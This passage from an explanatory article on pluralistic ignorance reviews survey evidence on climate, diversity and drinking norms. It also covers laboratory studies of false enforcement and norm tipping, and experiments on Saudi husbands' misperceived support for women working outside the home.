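Americans also misjudge one another's views on diversity. According to PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion*, people underestimated agreement with statements in favor of diversity and overestimated agreement with statements against it. The respondent's age, gender, race and region made little difference. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggested that the media may contribute to this misperception by often reporting acts of discrimination but rarely reporting the widespread support for diversity.

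Geiger and colleagues also surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries in 2022. Respondents chose one of five answers: humans are mainly responsible for climate change, humans are partly responsible, the climate is changing but humans are not responsible, the climate is not changing, or "don't know". They then estimated their fellow citizens' views by dividing 100 percent among the same answers. Geiger and colleagues took the true shares from a 2020 YouGov poll. In every country, respondents underestimated the share of people who thought humans were at least partly responsible.

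The table compares the results for four of these countries with those of the two other climate surveys.

| Survey | View | Share who held it | Average guess | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues, 125 countries | Would give 1% of income for the climate | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Sparkman and colleagues, United States | Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% | 30 |
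| Geiger and colleagues, Brazil | Humans are mainly or partly responsible | 88% | 67.2% | 20.8 |
| Geiger and colleagues, Poland | Same | 82% | 62.3% | 19.7 |
| Geiger and colleagues, China | Same | 87% | 74.4% | 12.6 |
| Geiger and colleagues, Indonesia | Same | 71% | 63.5% | 7.5 |

In all 11 countries that Geiger and colleagues studied, the average guess was above 60 percent. Respondents underestimated the size of the majority, but on average they knew it was a majority. Geiger and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance. It meets Miller's looser definition, but for the average respondent it does not meet the strict one.

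### Guesses that drift toward 50 percent

Many of these gaps may have little to do with norms. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by David Landy and colleagues for the finding that people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. If so, surveys on almost any lopsided question will seem to show that people in the majority underestimate how many others agree with them.

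The habit can be sensible. Someone who knows little about a proportion may reasonably start from a default, such as half, and move only part of the way toward what the evidence suggests, because the evidence may be poor. A common way to model this uses odds, meaning the number of people who hold a view for each person who doesn't:

guessed odds = (true odds)^w × (starting odds)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the guesser puts on the evidence. If the starting guess is 50 percent, the starting odds are 1 and can be ignored, so with w = 0.5 the guessed odds are the square root of the true odds. A view held by 80 percent of people has odds of 4 to 1, so people guess 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A view held by 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, so people guess 1 to 2, or 33 percent. They underestimate the majority and overestimate the minority by 13 points each. The formula predicts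 the same errors whether the subject is segregation or left-handedness.

Some respondents may also say "50" when they mean they have no idea. Suppose the true share is 80 percent, 60 percent of respondents answer 50 for this reason, and the rest know the right figure. The average guess is then 62 percent, 18 points too low, even though nobody in the sample thinks the majority is a minority.

The affirmative action results look very much like this. Gavrilets and colleagues describe the bias there as reversing between countries, but one would expect that reversal if people everywhere guessed too close to the middle. Such guesses could also explain O'Gorman's finding, since support for strict segregation was a minority view, and the results for the paired statements about diversity. Social pressure may still have played a part, because people would also overestimate the minority and underestimate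 the majority if a vocal minority misled everyone else. These results therefore cannot settle which explanation is right.

Geiger and colleagues' figures give the drift explanation more specific support. In Brazil, 55 percent of people thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change, and respondents guessed about 43 percent. In China, 23 percent thought so, and respondents guessed about 40 percent. The true figures differ by 32 points but the guesses by only a few, so the guesses reflect little knowledge of either country.

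The number of answer options may also affect the guesses. Someone with no information who has to divide 100 percent among five options might put 20 percent on each, which gives 40 percent to the two that hold humans responsible. A Brazilian whose guess was halfway between 40 percent and the true figure of 88 would say 64 percent, and the actual average was 67. In all 11 countries the average guess fell between 40 percent and the true figure, so a pull toward an even split could by itself explain all of these gaps.

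The two larger climate gaps are harder to explain this way. Drift toward 50 percent can shrink a majority but never turn it into a minority, and the average guesses in those surveys were 43 and 37 percent. In the formula, with w = 0.5, people would have to start from a default of about 20 percent to guess 43 when the truth is 69, and from about 15 percent to guess 37 when the truth is 67. People with such low defaults already assume that most others are unwilling to give money or opposed to the tax, and that assumption still needs explaining. The drift objection still applies to part of the gap, because uncertainty may keep people from abandoning the assumption.

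Several findings do not involve guessing a percentage. In the Princeton ratings, a pull toward the middle of the scale could not have raised an average of 5.3 to 7. Perkins and Berkowitz asked students only to choose the statement that best described the campus, and most chose one that fewer than a fifth personally endorsed. Miller also cites a 1972 study by John Packard and Donald Willower in which few schoolteachers supported a strict, distrustful approach to controlling pupils, but most believed that most of their colleagues did.

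If drift toward the middle were the only cause, countries with similar support should have similar gaps. Yet the gap was 13 points in China, where 87 percent held humans at least partly responsible, and 20 points in Poland, where 82 percent did. That 7-point difference is larger than the uncertainty in either estimate. Bursztyn and colleagues pointed to two causes of the misperceptions in their 60 countries, which were that people give minority views too much weight and that they rely on gender stereotypes. In less equal countries, for example, people particularly underestimated men's support for women's rights. Drift alone would not produce errors that depend on whether the question is about men or women.

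Geiger and colleagues argue from their data on 55 countries that pluralistic ignorance depends on culture as well as on how people handle numbers. Gavrilets and colleagues cite the comparison between tight and loose cultures as consistent with their model. But the raw gaps were, if anything, larger in tight cultures, where people were more willing to contribute, which left more room to underestimate them. The gap was larger in loose cultures only after Geiger and colleagues adjusted for actual willingness, and then by about 3 points for each step on the tightness scale. The 90 percent credible interval ran from about −0.6 to 6.5, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Geiger and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and it is a weak answer to the drift objection.

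The average gap is therefore a poor measure of pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. A better measure is the share of people who think the majority is on the wrong side, which can't be worked out from the average guess. An average guess of 43 percent means only that at least 14 percent of respondents guessed below half, because in principle the other 86 percent could all have said exactly 50. The real share is probably much higher, but to measure it researchers would need to report the whole distribution of guesses or ask respondents whether most people hold the view. In Geiger and colleagues' survey, fewer than half the respondents in Japan, China and Indonesia underestimated the consensus at all, although the average gaps in those countries were 14, 13 and 8 points. Some respondents must have guessed far too low, while others were close to the truth or too high.

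### Answers that flatter the respondent

A gap can also appear because people misreport their own views. The Society Pages, a sociology website, raises this possibility about figures on student drinking. About 21 percent of students reported drinking 10 to 29 times in the previous month, while students believed that more than half of their peers drank that often. The gap is too large to be explained by guesses drifting toward 50 percent, but students may have understated their own drinking. If so, their guesses were closer to the truth than they appear.

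The climate survey is especially open to this objection. Gallup interviews people in person or by telephone, so respondents were not anonymous, and saying yes committed them to nothing. For misreporting to explain the entire gap, nearly four in ten of those who said yes (26 of the 69 percentage points) would have to have been insincere. That seems high, but a smaller share combined with drift could explain the gap.

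The two questions also differ, since interviewers asked people whether they would be willing to give, and then how many others *are* willing. A respondent might expect most people to say yes to an interviewer but doubt that they would pay, and so give a low guess that might be right. Asking how many others would say yes would remove this ambiguity, but it would also change what the guess measures.

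The wish to look good explains some gaps between private views and guesses about others better than it explains others. People who exaggerate their willingness to give must think the interviewer would approve, so this explanation implies some awareness that giving is well regarded. At Princeton, where heavy drinking was part of social life, admitting discomfort with it would less obviously make a student look good, at least to other students. But an adult researcher was asking, and students may have guessed what a researcher would want to hear.

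Researchers can check whether people report their private views honestly by also letting them express those views without stating them openly. Economists studying Saudi husbands did this with a list experiment. The surveys of drinking and climate attitudes mostly compare a direct answer with a guess about others, so their estimates of private opinion depend on people answering frankly.

### Whose opinion people are guessing

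The size of the gap depends on which group the question names. Andre and colleagues asked about "100 other respondents," a group that closely matches the people whose answers they used to check the guesses. Geiger and colleagues' comparison is looser because they took the guesses from a 2022 online panel, in which 57.5 percent of respondents had a university degree, and the true figures from the 2020 poll. They adjusted the panel so that its climate beliefs matched that poll, but the respondents' acquaintances were probably still more educated than the country as a whole.

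Even a survey that perfectly matches private views with guesses about others may cover the wrong group, because the people whose approval matters to someone are seldom a cross-section of the country. Suppose that two-thirds of a country supports a carbon tax, but only 40 percent of people in one rural town do. A supporter in the town who guesses that 40 percent of the country agrees with her is wrong by about 27 points. But if she keeps quiet because of her neighbors, she has judged them correctly, since she is in the minority among them. Researchers using a national survey would still count her as a case of pluralistic ignorance.

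Conversely, a person might know the national figure from the news and still misjudge a spouse's family or the regulars at a local bar. Prentice and Miller's study of friends is valuable partly because they asked about a group that students would want to please. Its weakness is that each student had different friends in mind, and Prentice and Miller could not compare a student's guess with what those friends thought. If students' friends were a fair sample of the campus, the guesses were too high on average, but a student whose friends were enthusiastic drinkers might have been right about them.

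### What the beliefs do

A survey can show whether people privately reject a norm and whether they misjudge what others in their group think, although people may not answer frankly and the wording of questions can affect their answers. It is much harder to learn from a survey whether people go along with a practice because of that misjudgment.

Students who drink more tend to think their peers drink more. Schroeder and Prentice cite a long line of research in which perceived drinking or drug use among peers was one of the most consistent predictors of adolescents' own use, but note that few of these studies directly addressed causality. Perkins told The Daily Princetonian that a student's idea of the norm influences his behavior more than anything else. But heavy drinkers are likely to spend evenings with other heavy drinkers and may therefore overestimate the campus average, which would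 produce the same correlation.

Prentice and Miller's semester-long study is stronger because it followed the same students over time, and the men's attitudes moved toward a norm they had misjudged. But the study did not randomly assign the men's beliefs. A semester of parties might have made them more comfortable with drinking regardless of what they believed about the average student, and the women, who held the same kind of mistaken belief, did not change. The study also measured attitudes, not how much anyone drank. To the extent that the men came to accept the norm, their later drinking would not be pluralistic ignorance, because they no longer privately rejected the norm.

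The keg ban results are consistent with causation in either direction. Feeling out of step may have led students to withdraw from campus life and keep quiet about the ban, as Prentice and Miller's account suggests. But students who already felt alienated may have been quicker to assume that their opinions were unusual.

The climate surveys provide even less evidence about behavior. People who say they would give 1 percent of their income may not do so because they think others won't, but also because nobody collects the money, because it is expensive, or because they never meant it. In their 11-country survey, Geiger and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the respondents how many of their fellow citizens held humans responsible for climate change. Those respondents were no more willing to change how they lived than the rest.

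## Laboratory groups that get stuck with a norm they dislike

Surveys depend on honest answers and seldom show why people comply with a norm. Laboratory researchers can get around both problems. They can pay each participant more for one choice than another, so they know which one the participant prefers, or they can ask everyone to judge something whose quality is already known. They can then change what participants know about one another and see whether behavior changes.

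Norms usually take years to form, but strangers in a laboratory have about an hour. Miller notes in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the laboratory method was poorly suited to studying gaps between attitudes and norms, which is one reason social psychologists largely neglected the subject for 50 years. When they returned to it, they started with mistakes that a group can make within minutes.

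### Misreading other people's silence

In 1970, Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed that pluralistic ignorance helps explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when other witnesses are present. Each witness is alarmed, sees the others doing nothing, and concludes that they have found no reason to act.

Miller and McFarland applied the same reasoning to the classroom in 1987, giving participants a confusing assignment. Embarrassed participants thought the others had understood it, a result Miller and McFarland summed up as "no one is certain, but everyone is certain that everyone else is certain". Participants had no evidence that the others understood, since everyone had the same assignment and behaved the same way.

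Merton had associated pluralistic ignorance with groups whose members can hardly observe one another, but Miller and McFarland argued that in cases like these, people misjudge what others think because they can see how others behave. Someone who faced the emergency alone would probably assume that anyone else would be just as worried. If this is right, students who couldn't see whether their classmates had raised their hands would be less likely to think they were the only ones who were confused.

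### Criticizing a dissenter one agrees with

Embarrassment may keep people quiet about a norm they doubt, but it does not explain why they pressure others to support it. The Emperor's Dilemma model assumes they do this to look sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested that assumption in three experiments in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*.

In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates tasted three cups of nonalcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and cup C contained the same wine with added vinegar. Each student graded the cups from A to F after seeing the grades of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated. These four gave cup A high marks and cup B mostly Ds, lower than their grades for cup C. A sixth taster, also simulated, then gave cups A and B the same top grade. Finally, each student graded the other tasters' ability to judge wine. Half believed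 the group would see these grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous.

Of the 51 students whose data were not lost in a computer crash, 27 rated cup B below the identical cup A. These 27 favored the four tasters who had formed the consensus over the dissenter when grading publicly, but favored the dissenter when grading anonymously. Students who had not gone along with the consensus favored the dissenter in both conditions.

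Some of the 27 may not have been giving in to pressure. Eleven students rated cup B above cup A, against the consensus, so people evidently sometimes taste a difference between identical wines. Without any pressure, about as many would presumably have preferred cup A, so perhaps 11 or more of the 27 did so sincerely. But sincere preferences don't explain why the grades for the dissenter depended on who would see them, since Willer and colleagues randomly assigned students to the public and anonymous conditions.

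The second experiment used a text instead of wine. Willer and colleagues gave 76 students a passage attributed to a fictitious Harvard professor. It came from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The 16 students who evaluated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a four-point scale, between a C and a D. The 60 who evaluated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73, close to a B. When their grades were public, those who had praised the text then graded a dissenting reader lower than the readers who had agreed with them. In private they graded the dissenter about the same as the others, which suggests that they were more unsure about the text than secretly convinced that it was nonsense.

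In a pilot study with 18 participants, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar and gave low marks to the good wine, and participants ignored them. Willer and colleagues concluded that where the social pressure is mild, people may go along with a false consensus only if they have some doubt about their own judgment. If so, the results apply less well to norms people firmly reject, although the risk of losing friends or a job might make people conform even when they are more certain.

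The third experiment examined how observers interpret such criticism. Forty-five students read the same text and learned about a person who had praised it in a group discussion. Half were told that this person had then rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest were told that the person had rated both at 5. The students then guessed how the person had rated the text in an earlier anonymous questionnaire. They guessed an average of 7.7 out of 10 for the person who had marked down the critic and 6.3 for the person who hadn't. They also suspected the first person less of pretending. Their own opinions of the text had no effect on their guesses, so even students who thought it was nonsense took the low rating of the critic to be sincere.

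This supports the last link in the Emperor's Dilemma, in which observers mistake a false enforcer for a believer. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if observers make this mistake, a norm will be enforced as long as a group has insecure members who want to look loyal. However, Willer and colleagues tested each link separately, and the observers had not been under pressure to conform. Someone who had just faked approval might be quicker to suspect others of doing the same. Criticizing others also had no downside for participants in these experiments, and Willer and colleagues expected less criticism if it did. No group could have escaped the false consensus, because the four people who upheld it were simulated.

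### Groups that could escape but didn't

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave real groups the chance to abandon a norm. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and divided them into 54 groups, most with 20 people. In every round, each student was paired at random with another and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, and every group settled on it. The payoffs then changed for more and more students, until everyone earned more by choosing green.

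Students who chose a different color from their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other color. The first students to switch to green therefore paid the most. Let b be the extra amount a student earns from the color they prefer, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group choosing green. Suppose the penalty is p multiplied by the share choosing the opposite color. A student who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². For a student who chooses blue it is pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), so choosing green pays when

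q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

This matches the tipping threshold in the paper, the share of the group that must have switched before a student should switch even if he thinks his choice will influence nobody. In the baseline condition, b was about 14 percent of p, so the threshold was 43 percent, or about nine students in a group of 20. A student who switched alone would lose about seven times as much as he gained.

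Someone might still go first in the hope of bringing the change forward. In the model, each student has a personal threshold of

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p

where γ is the number of rounds by which the student thinks switching now will speed up the change. A student with a threshold below zero will switch before anyone else does. In the baseline condition, this takes a belief that one person can bring the change forward by more than six rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the students' choices that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91, which implies that about 1 percent of students were that optimistic. In the condition with the lowest threshold, 23 percent, less than one round is enough, and about two-thirds of students would have been willing to go first.

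All six baseline groups stayed with blue to the end, although by then everyone would have earned more if they had all switched. Andreoni and colleagues had told the students how, and how fast, preferences would change, in order to rule out pluralistic ignorance. Like the concert audience, the students were stuck even though they knew what the others wanted.

### When preferences are hidden

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, tested whether bad norms persist because people are uncertain about one another's preferences or only because nobody wants to deviate alone. If the only obstacle is deviating alone, telling people what the others prefer should not help. The results clearly supported the first explanation, pluralistic ignorance. A bad norm was also more likely to persist when social interactions were strong, meaning that people's payoffs depended heavily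 on doing what others did.

The threshold formula can reconcile this result with the baseline groups in San Diego. Suppose nearly everyone in a group of 20 prefers green and the tipping threshold is 30 percent, so six people have to switch. A student who thinks only four others prefer green expects at most five people to switch, himself included, and has no reason to try. If he learns that 18 others prefer green, he can expect enough of them to follow. If the threshold is close to zero, he will switch whatever he believes about the others, and if it is 43 percent, he may stay with blue even if he knows they all want green. Misperception should therefore matter most when the pressure to conform is moderate.

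Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, studied groups in which a minority opinion gradually became the majority's private view. They found that members of the new majority could keep conforming to the old majority's opinion. Like the San Diego groups, they once had good reason to conform, and that history influenced what they expected of one another.

### Which remedies worked

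Andreoni and colleagues tried eight changes to the baseline game, with six groups playing each one. The first three in the table altered the tipping threshold, and the other five left it at 43 percent.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
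| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who switched early | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Larger benefits and smaller penalties had the effects the model predicted, and across the first four conditions it correctly classified 23 of 24 groups. But when students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially if they had just lost money through a mismatch. Andreoni and colleagues think they were trying to avoid the costs of the transition. This resembles false enforcement, since people who would benefit from a change made it harder for one another, but they did so to avoid losses rather than to look sincere.

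The poll was the most effective way to change a group's expectations without changing its payoffs. By round 14, students could already work out that a clear majority probably preferred green, so the poll told them little about preferences. It probably worked mainly by giving everyone a reason to expect the others to switch. So when a group abandons a norm after a public poll, its members had not necessarily misjudged the majority. They may have known what most people wanted and needed a signal to move together. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking people to guess the result beforehand, or by telling some people the result privately and announcing it publicly to others.

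Communication can provide a similar signal. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an earlier experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which groups of six had ten rounds to contribute enough money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. For the first three rounds, a computer forced three poor players to pay the maximum and three rich players to pay nothing. Once players could choose, the rich continued to pay much less. Letting players announce their planned contributions greatly improved the groups' chances of preventing the disaster, although the announcements were not binding. But this pattern suited the rich players, so unlike blue among the San Diego students, it was not a norm that most members came to dislike.

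The reward went to the four students who had chosen the winning color for longest. Every group had a core of early switchers as a result, but only three groups followed them. Andreoni and colleagues point out that such a reward motivates the people most willing to lead but doesn't motivate those slightly less willing, and a group needs both. Students with instant information made fewer attempts to start a change than those in the baseline, apparently because it showed would-be leaders how few people had joined them.

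With only six groups in each condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. Even if groups of ten and groups of 20 were equally likely to switch, all three switches would occur in the smaller groups about one time in 11. The results for the poll and for the lower thresholds are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Committed minorities

In San Diego, the leaders were ordinary participants, and most of them lost money by leading, even when their group followed. Other researchers have planted people who never give up. In an experiment published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a picture, then introduced a minority who insisted on another name. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* reports that a committed minority of about 20 percent could overturn the established name. *The 25 percent tipping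 point for social change*, a summary for general readers in Atlas of Science, gives a slightly higher figure.

Both figures are well below the 51 percent that standard economic theory predicts. The formula for the San Diego game also gives 50 percent when neither option is better (b = 0), as with two equally good names. The figures may be lower than predicted because people don't see the whole group. They judge by their recent partners, so someone who happens to meet several of the minority in a row may switch and then influence others.

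The minority's location in a network may also matter. In an earlier study of online health communities, Centola found that behaviors spread further in tightly clustered networks than in random ones, because people in a cluster heard the same message from several contacts. Local contacts also helped the unpopular norm spread in the Emperor's Dilemma, so clustering may help a minority impose a norm as well as end one.

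These experiments do not involve pluralistic ignorance, because participants had no reason to dislike the original name. They also don't show where a committed minority would come from, since Centola and colleagues supplied one. The San Diego students had to decide for themselves whether leading was worth the cost. Those who tried to lead tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conformity. Men and women were about equally willing.

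### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Every norm in these experiments was invented, and the students faced little risk in breaking it. In San Diego, sessions lasted less than 75 minutes and students earned an average of $36.10, including $10 for showing up. The blue norm had existed for minutes, so nobody had grown up with it or built a reputation on it. Willer and colleagues studied undergraduates who dealt with strangers through a computer, and suggested that false enforcement might be stronger in religious, military or professional groups, whose members depend on one another for approval.

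The threshold formula depends only on the ratio of benefit to penalty, so small stakes are less of a problem than they may seem. But the model succeeded in a game where the researchers knew that ratio. To predict whether an office will stop working late or a town will drop a custom, someone would have to measure what people expect to gain from the change and what they fear losing by going first, and those amounts can differ widely from person to person. The game also ended with everyone preferring green. In most real groups some people still favor the old norm, and they may go on punishing those who leave it after the rest have stopped.

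## The Saudi experiments on women working outside the home

In 2017, fewer than 15 percent of Saudi women aged 15 or over had a job, and far fewer worked outside the home. By custom, a husband usually had the final say on whether his wife worked outside the home. Unlike the students who chose colors in San Diego, a husband who broke with the custom had to face neighbors and relatives. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, suspected that husbands were enforcing a restriction that most of them privately rejected. They changed what randomly chosen people believed about others' views and recorded what those people did next, which most of the surveys on drinking and climate did not do.

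### Guessing what the neighbors think

In October 2017, a survey company recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with some college education, for sessions of 30 in a Riyadh hotel. The men in each session came from one area of the city. The average man said he knew 15 of the other 29, so the men were guessing about people they might meet again.

The men answered anonymously on their own phones, in chairs facing alternating directions so that nobody could read a neighbor's screen. After some questions about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance, they said whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home". Each man then guessed how many of the other 29 had agreed, and the man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

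Overall, 87 percent agreed, but the men's average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of them underestimated the support in their own session. The median guess was 67 percent, however, so at least half the men knew that supporters were in the majority. By the strict definition, those men were not pluralistically ignorant about the others in the room. But a man who expects a third of his neighbors to disapprove may still keep his wife at home.

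The men were more pessimistic about their neighborhoods. Interviewers phoned them three to five months later and asked how many of 30 randomly chosen residents would support women working outside the home. Men who had received no information guessed 44 percent. Nobody polled those residents, but the guess was probably far too low, since 74 percent of Saudi men over 35 in the 2010–2011 Arab Barometer, a regional poll, agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished.

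### Correcting the guess

After everyone in a session had answered, a randomly chosen half of the men saw charts showing how many in the session had agreed, and the other half did not. All of them then read about a Saudi start-up that matches women with employers, and chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for the service. The service would send each wife a weekly email listing nearby jobs outside the home. To sign up, a man had to give up the gift card and enter his wife's contact details.

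Of the men who saw the chart, 32 percent signed up their wives, compared with 23.5 percent of those who did not. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30. The increase came from the three-quarters of men who had underestimated support or, in a few cases, guessed it exactly. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 percent. Among men who had overestimated support, the rate was 31 percent without the chart and 28 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

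This is what one would expect if the belief was holding husbands back, because the chart showed more support than expected only to men who had guessed too low. Men whose guesses were further off also responded more strongly. Men who had overestimated support and saw no chart signed up at about the same rate as the underestimators who saw it.

The contrast between the two groups is uncertain, partly because only 126 men had overestimated support. If the chart had affected both groups equally, chance would still produce a contrast at least this large about one time in nine, or one time in five after Bursztyn and colleagues adjusted for the men's other characteristics.

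### Months later

In the follow-up calls, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked what the wives had done since the session. They got usable answers from 381 of the 500 men, and those who dropped out did not differ noticeably from those who stayed. In groups of roughly 190 men each, 31 informed men and 11 uninformed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home. Eleven informed men and two uninformed men said their wives had interviewed for one.

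Eighteen informed men and 14 uninformed men had wives working outside the home, a difference of two percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 points lower to 7.6 points higher, so the chart may have had no effect on employment or doubled it.

All these answers came from husbands describing what their wives had done. A man who had learned that his neighbors approved of working women might be more willing to mention or exaggerate a job application. Informed men were also more likely to say they would sign their wives up for driving lessons, but that question was hypothetical.

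The emailed job lists may have prompted some of the applications, whatever the husbands believed about their neighbors. But informed men were 8.5 points more likely to sign up their wives and 10.4 points more likely to report an application. So even if every additional sign-up had led to an application, the service would not quite account for the difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it does. Bursztyn and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the change in beliefs lasted. Informed men guessed that 57 percent of their neighbors would agree, 13 points more than uninformed men did.

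### Telling women instead of husbands

In early 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment that measured women's job choices rather than relying on self-reports. A Saudi survey company phoned 291 women who had shown interest in a one-day job interviewing people by phone from home for 200 riyals. It offered them the option of interviewing face to face in shopping malls instead, for 240 riyals with transport paid. Both versions involved interviewing men.

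Every woman heard that the company supported Vision 2030, a government development plan that encourages women to work. A random half also heard that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The company recorded each woman's choice and whether she turned up. The table compares the results with those for the husbands.

| Outcome | Not informed | Informed | Source |
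|---|---|---|---|
| Husband signed wife up for job service | 23.5% | 32.0% | Choice made in the session |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | Husband's report |
| Wife interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% | Husband's report |
| Wife working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% | Husband's report |
| Woman chose the mall job | 18.1% | 33.3% | Company's records |
| Woman chose the mall job and turned up | 15.3% | 26.5% | Company's records |

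The attendance records are the best evidence in the study that the information changed behavior, but they cover a single day's work, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not measure the women's beliefs. Some women may already have known that most men approved and taken the call as a sign that the mall job was respectable. The company also told them that the survey meant most young married men "support women working outside of the home", a stronger claim than the one the men had agreed with.

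### Checking for flattering answers

In early 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 online across Saudi Arabia, and 82 percent supported women working outside the home. Ninety-two percent of respondents underestimated that support, and the average gap between guessed and actual support was 25 points. The share who underestimated was higher than in the Riyadh experiment, perhaps because these men were guessing about strangers.

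Some men may have claimed to support working women because it sounded modern, even in an anonymous survey. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment. Half the men saw three statements on other labor issues, such as whether employers should favor Saudis over foreigners, and said only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same three and the statement about women. Because the researchers formed the two halves at random, both should agree with the original three equally often. The difference between their average counts therefore comes from the added statement:

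share who agree = average count with the statement − average count without it

Suppose men agree with an average of 1.7 statements on the short list and 2.5 on the long one. Then 80 percent agree with the added statement, but nobody can tell which men they are. An opponent of women's work can answer "two" without revealing his view. His answer reveals it only if he disagrees with all four statements and answers "none".

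The estimate from the list experiment was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly. Such estimates are imprecise because the other statements on the list add noise, but an error large enough to hide majority opposition is very unlikely.

In the climate survey, a low guess might have meant that respondents doubted the sincerity of others' answers. Bursztyn and colleagues also addressed this problem, by asking some men to guess how many others had said they agreed and the rest to guess how many privately agreed. The two sets of guesses were very similar.

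A further online survey, of 703 married men in early 2020, suggests why the misperception persists. Fifty-nine percent said their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men whose circles discussed it very often underestimated support by about four percentage points on average, while those whose circles discussed it very rarely underestimated it by about 40. This is consistent with silence causing the misperception, but Bursztyn and colleagues point out that causation could run the other way, since a man who expects disapproval may avoid the subject.

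### Other explanations

The chart may have persuaded some opponents that women should be allowed to work, which would raise sign-ups by changing men's views instead of freeing them to act on views they already held. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for the men's opinions again after showing the chart. Among the 65 men who had originally disagreed that women should be allowed to work, the chart raised sign-ups by about 11 percentage points from a base of about 11 percent, but with so few men this could easily be chance. Persuasion cannot explain most of the result, because the effect was just as large among men who already agreed.

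The chart hardly changed the men's estimates of how many firms had workplaces that women could join, although a man might have inferred from so many men's approval that more firms were hiring women. In the uninformed group, those estimates did not predict sign-ups once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

A bigger difficulty is that a man can think the law and his neighbors should let women work outside the home and still prefer that his own wife stay home. Even after seeing the chart, two-thirds of the men took the $5. Some may have had no use for the service, since 65 percent of the men in the experiment said their wives already worked. Almost all of these wives worked from home, most often answering customers' calls. If most husbands oppose the restriction but still prefer that their wives stay home, correcting the norm will help only the minority who want their wives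 to work outside it.

*Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force Participation* (Blaydes, Gengler and Lari, 2021) reports a telephone survey of 847 citizens of neighboring Qatar. Most respondents supported women working, both in general and in the case of their own wife or daughter, but their support depended heavily on the job. The survey described a hypothetical job for a sister or daughter and randomly varied its details. An estimated 72 percent would support her taking it if her colleagues were all women, but only 24 percent if the office was mixed. A higher salary made little difference.

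Most Qataris said they did not worry that others would think badly of a working woman or her family, and most believed that their friends and fellow citizens shared their views. Blaydes and colleagues therefore doubt that misperceived norms are the main barrier there. They propose that people in conservative societies first worry about whether others will accept women in a new part of public life and then, once acceptance is common knowledge, about how households will manage. If so, Saudi Arabia may have been at the earlier stage during the Riyadh experiment. The two surveys cannot confirm this sequence because each covered one country at one time. Qatar also differs from Saudi Arabia in that almost any citizen who wants a government job can get one.

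### The same question at King Saud University

*A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh three times during 2020, asking about both the rule and its consequences for families. As in the earlier study, students overwhelmingly agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home and underestimated how many others agreed. All the guesses that were far from the truth were too low.

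The answers about family life were very different. Only 14 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother works full time, and only 24 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women disagreed that a preschool child is likely to suffer. There was no hidden liberal majority on these questions. Many of the students' guesses about one another's answers were close, and those that missed mostly overestimated how many disagreed.

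In the last round, Alkhuzam and colleagues showed half the students the true level of support for women working. This did not change the students' own opinions or their expectations of having a job at 25 or 30, and it did not make them more willing to pay for a professional CV. One reason may be that students who were not shown the information already gave themselves an 83 percent chance of working at 25, which left little room for an increase.

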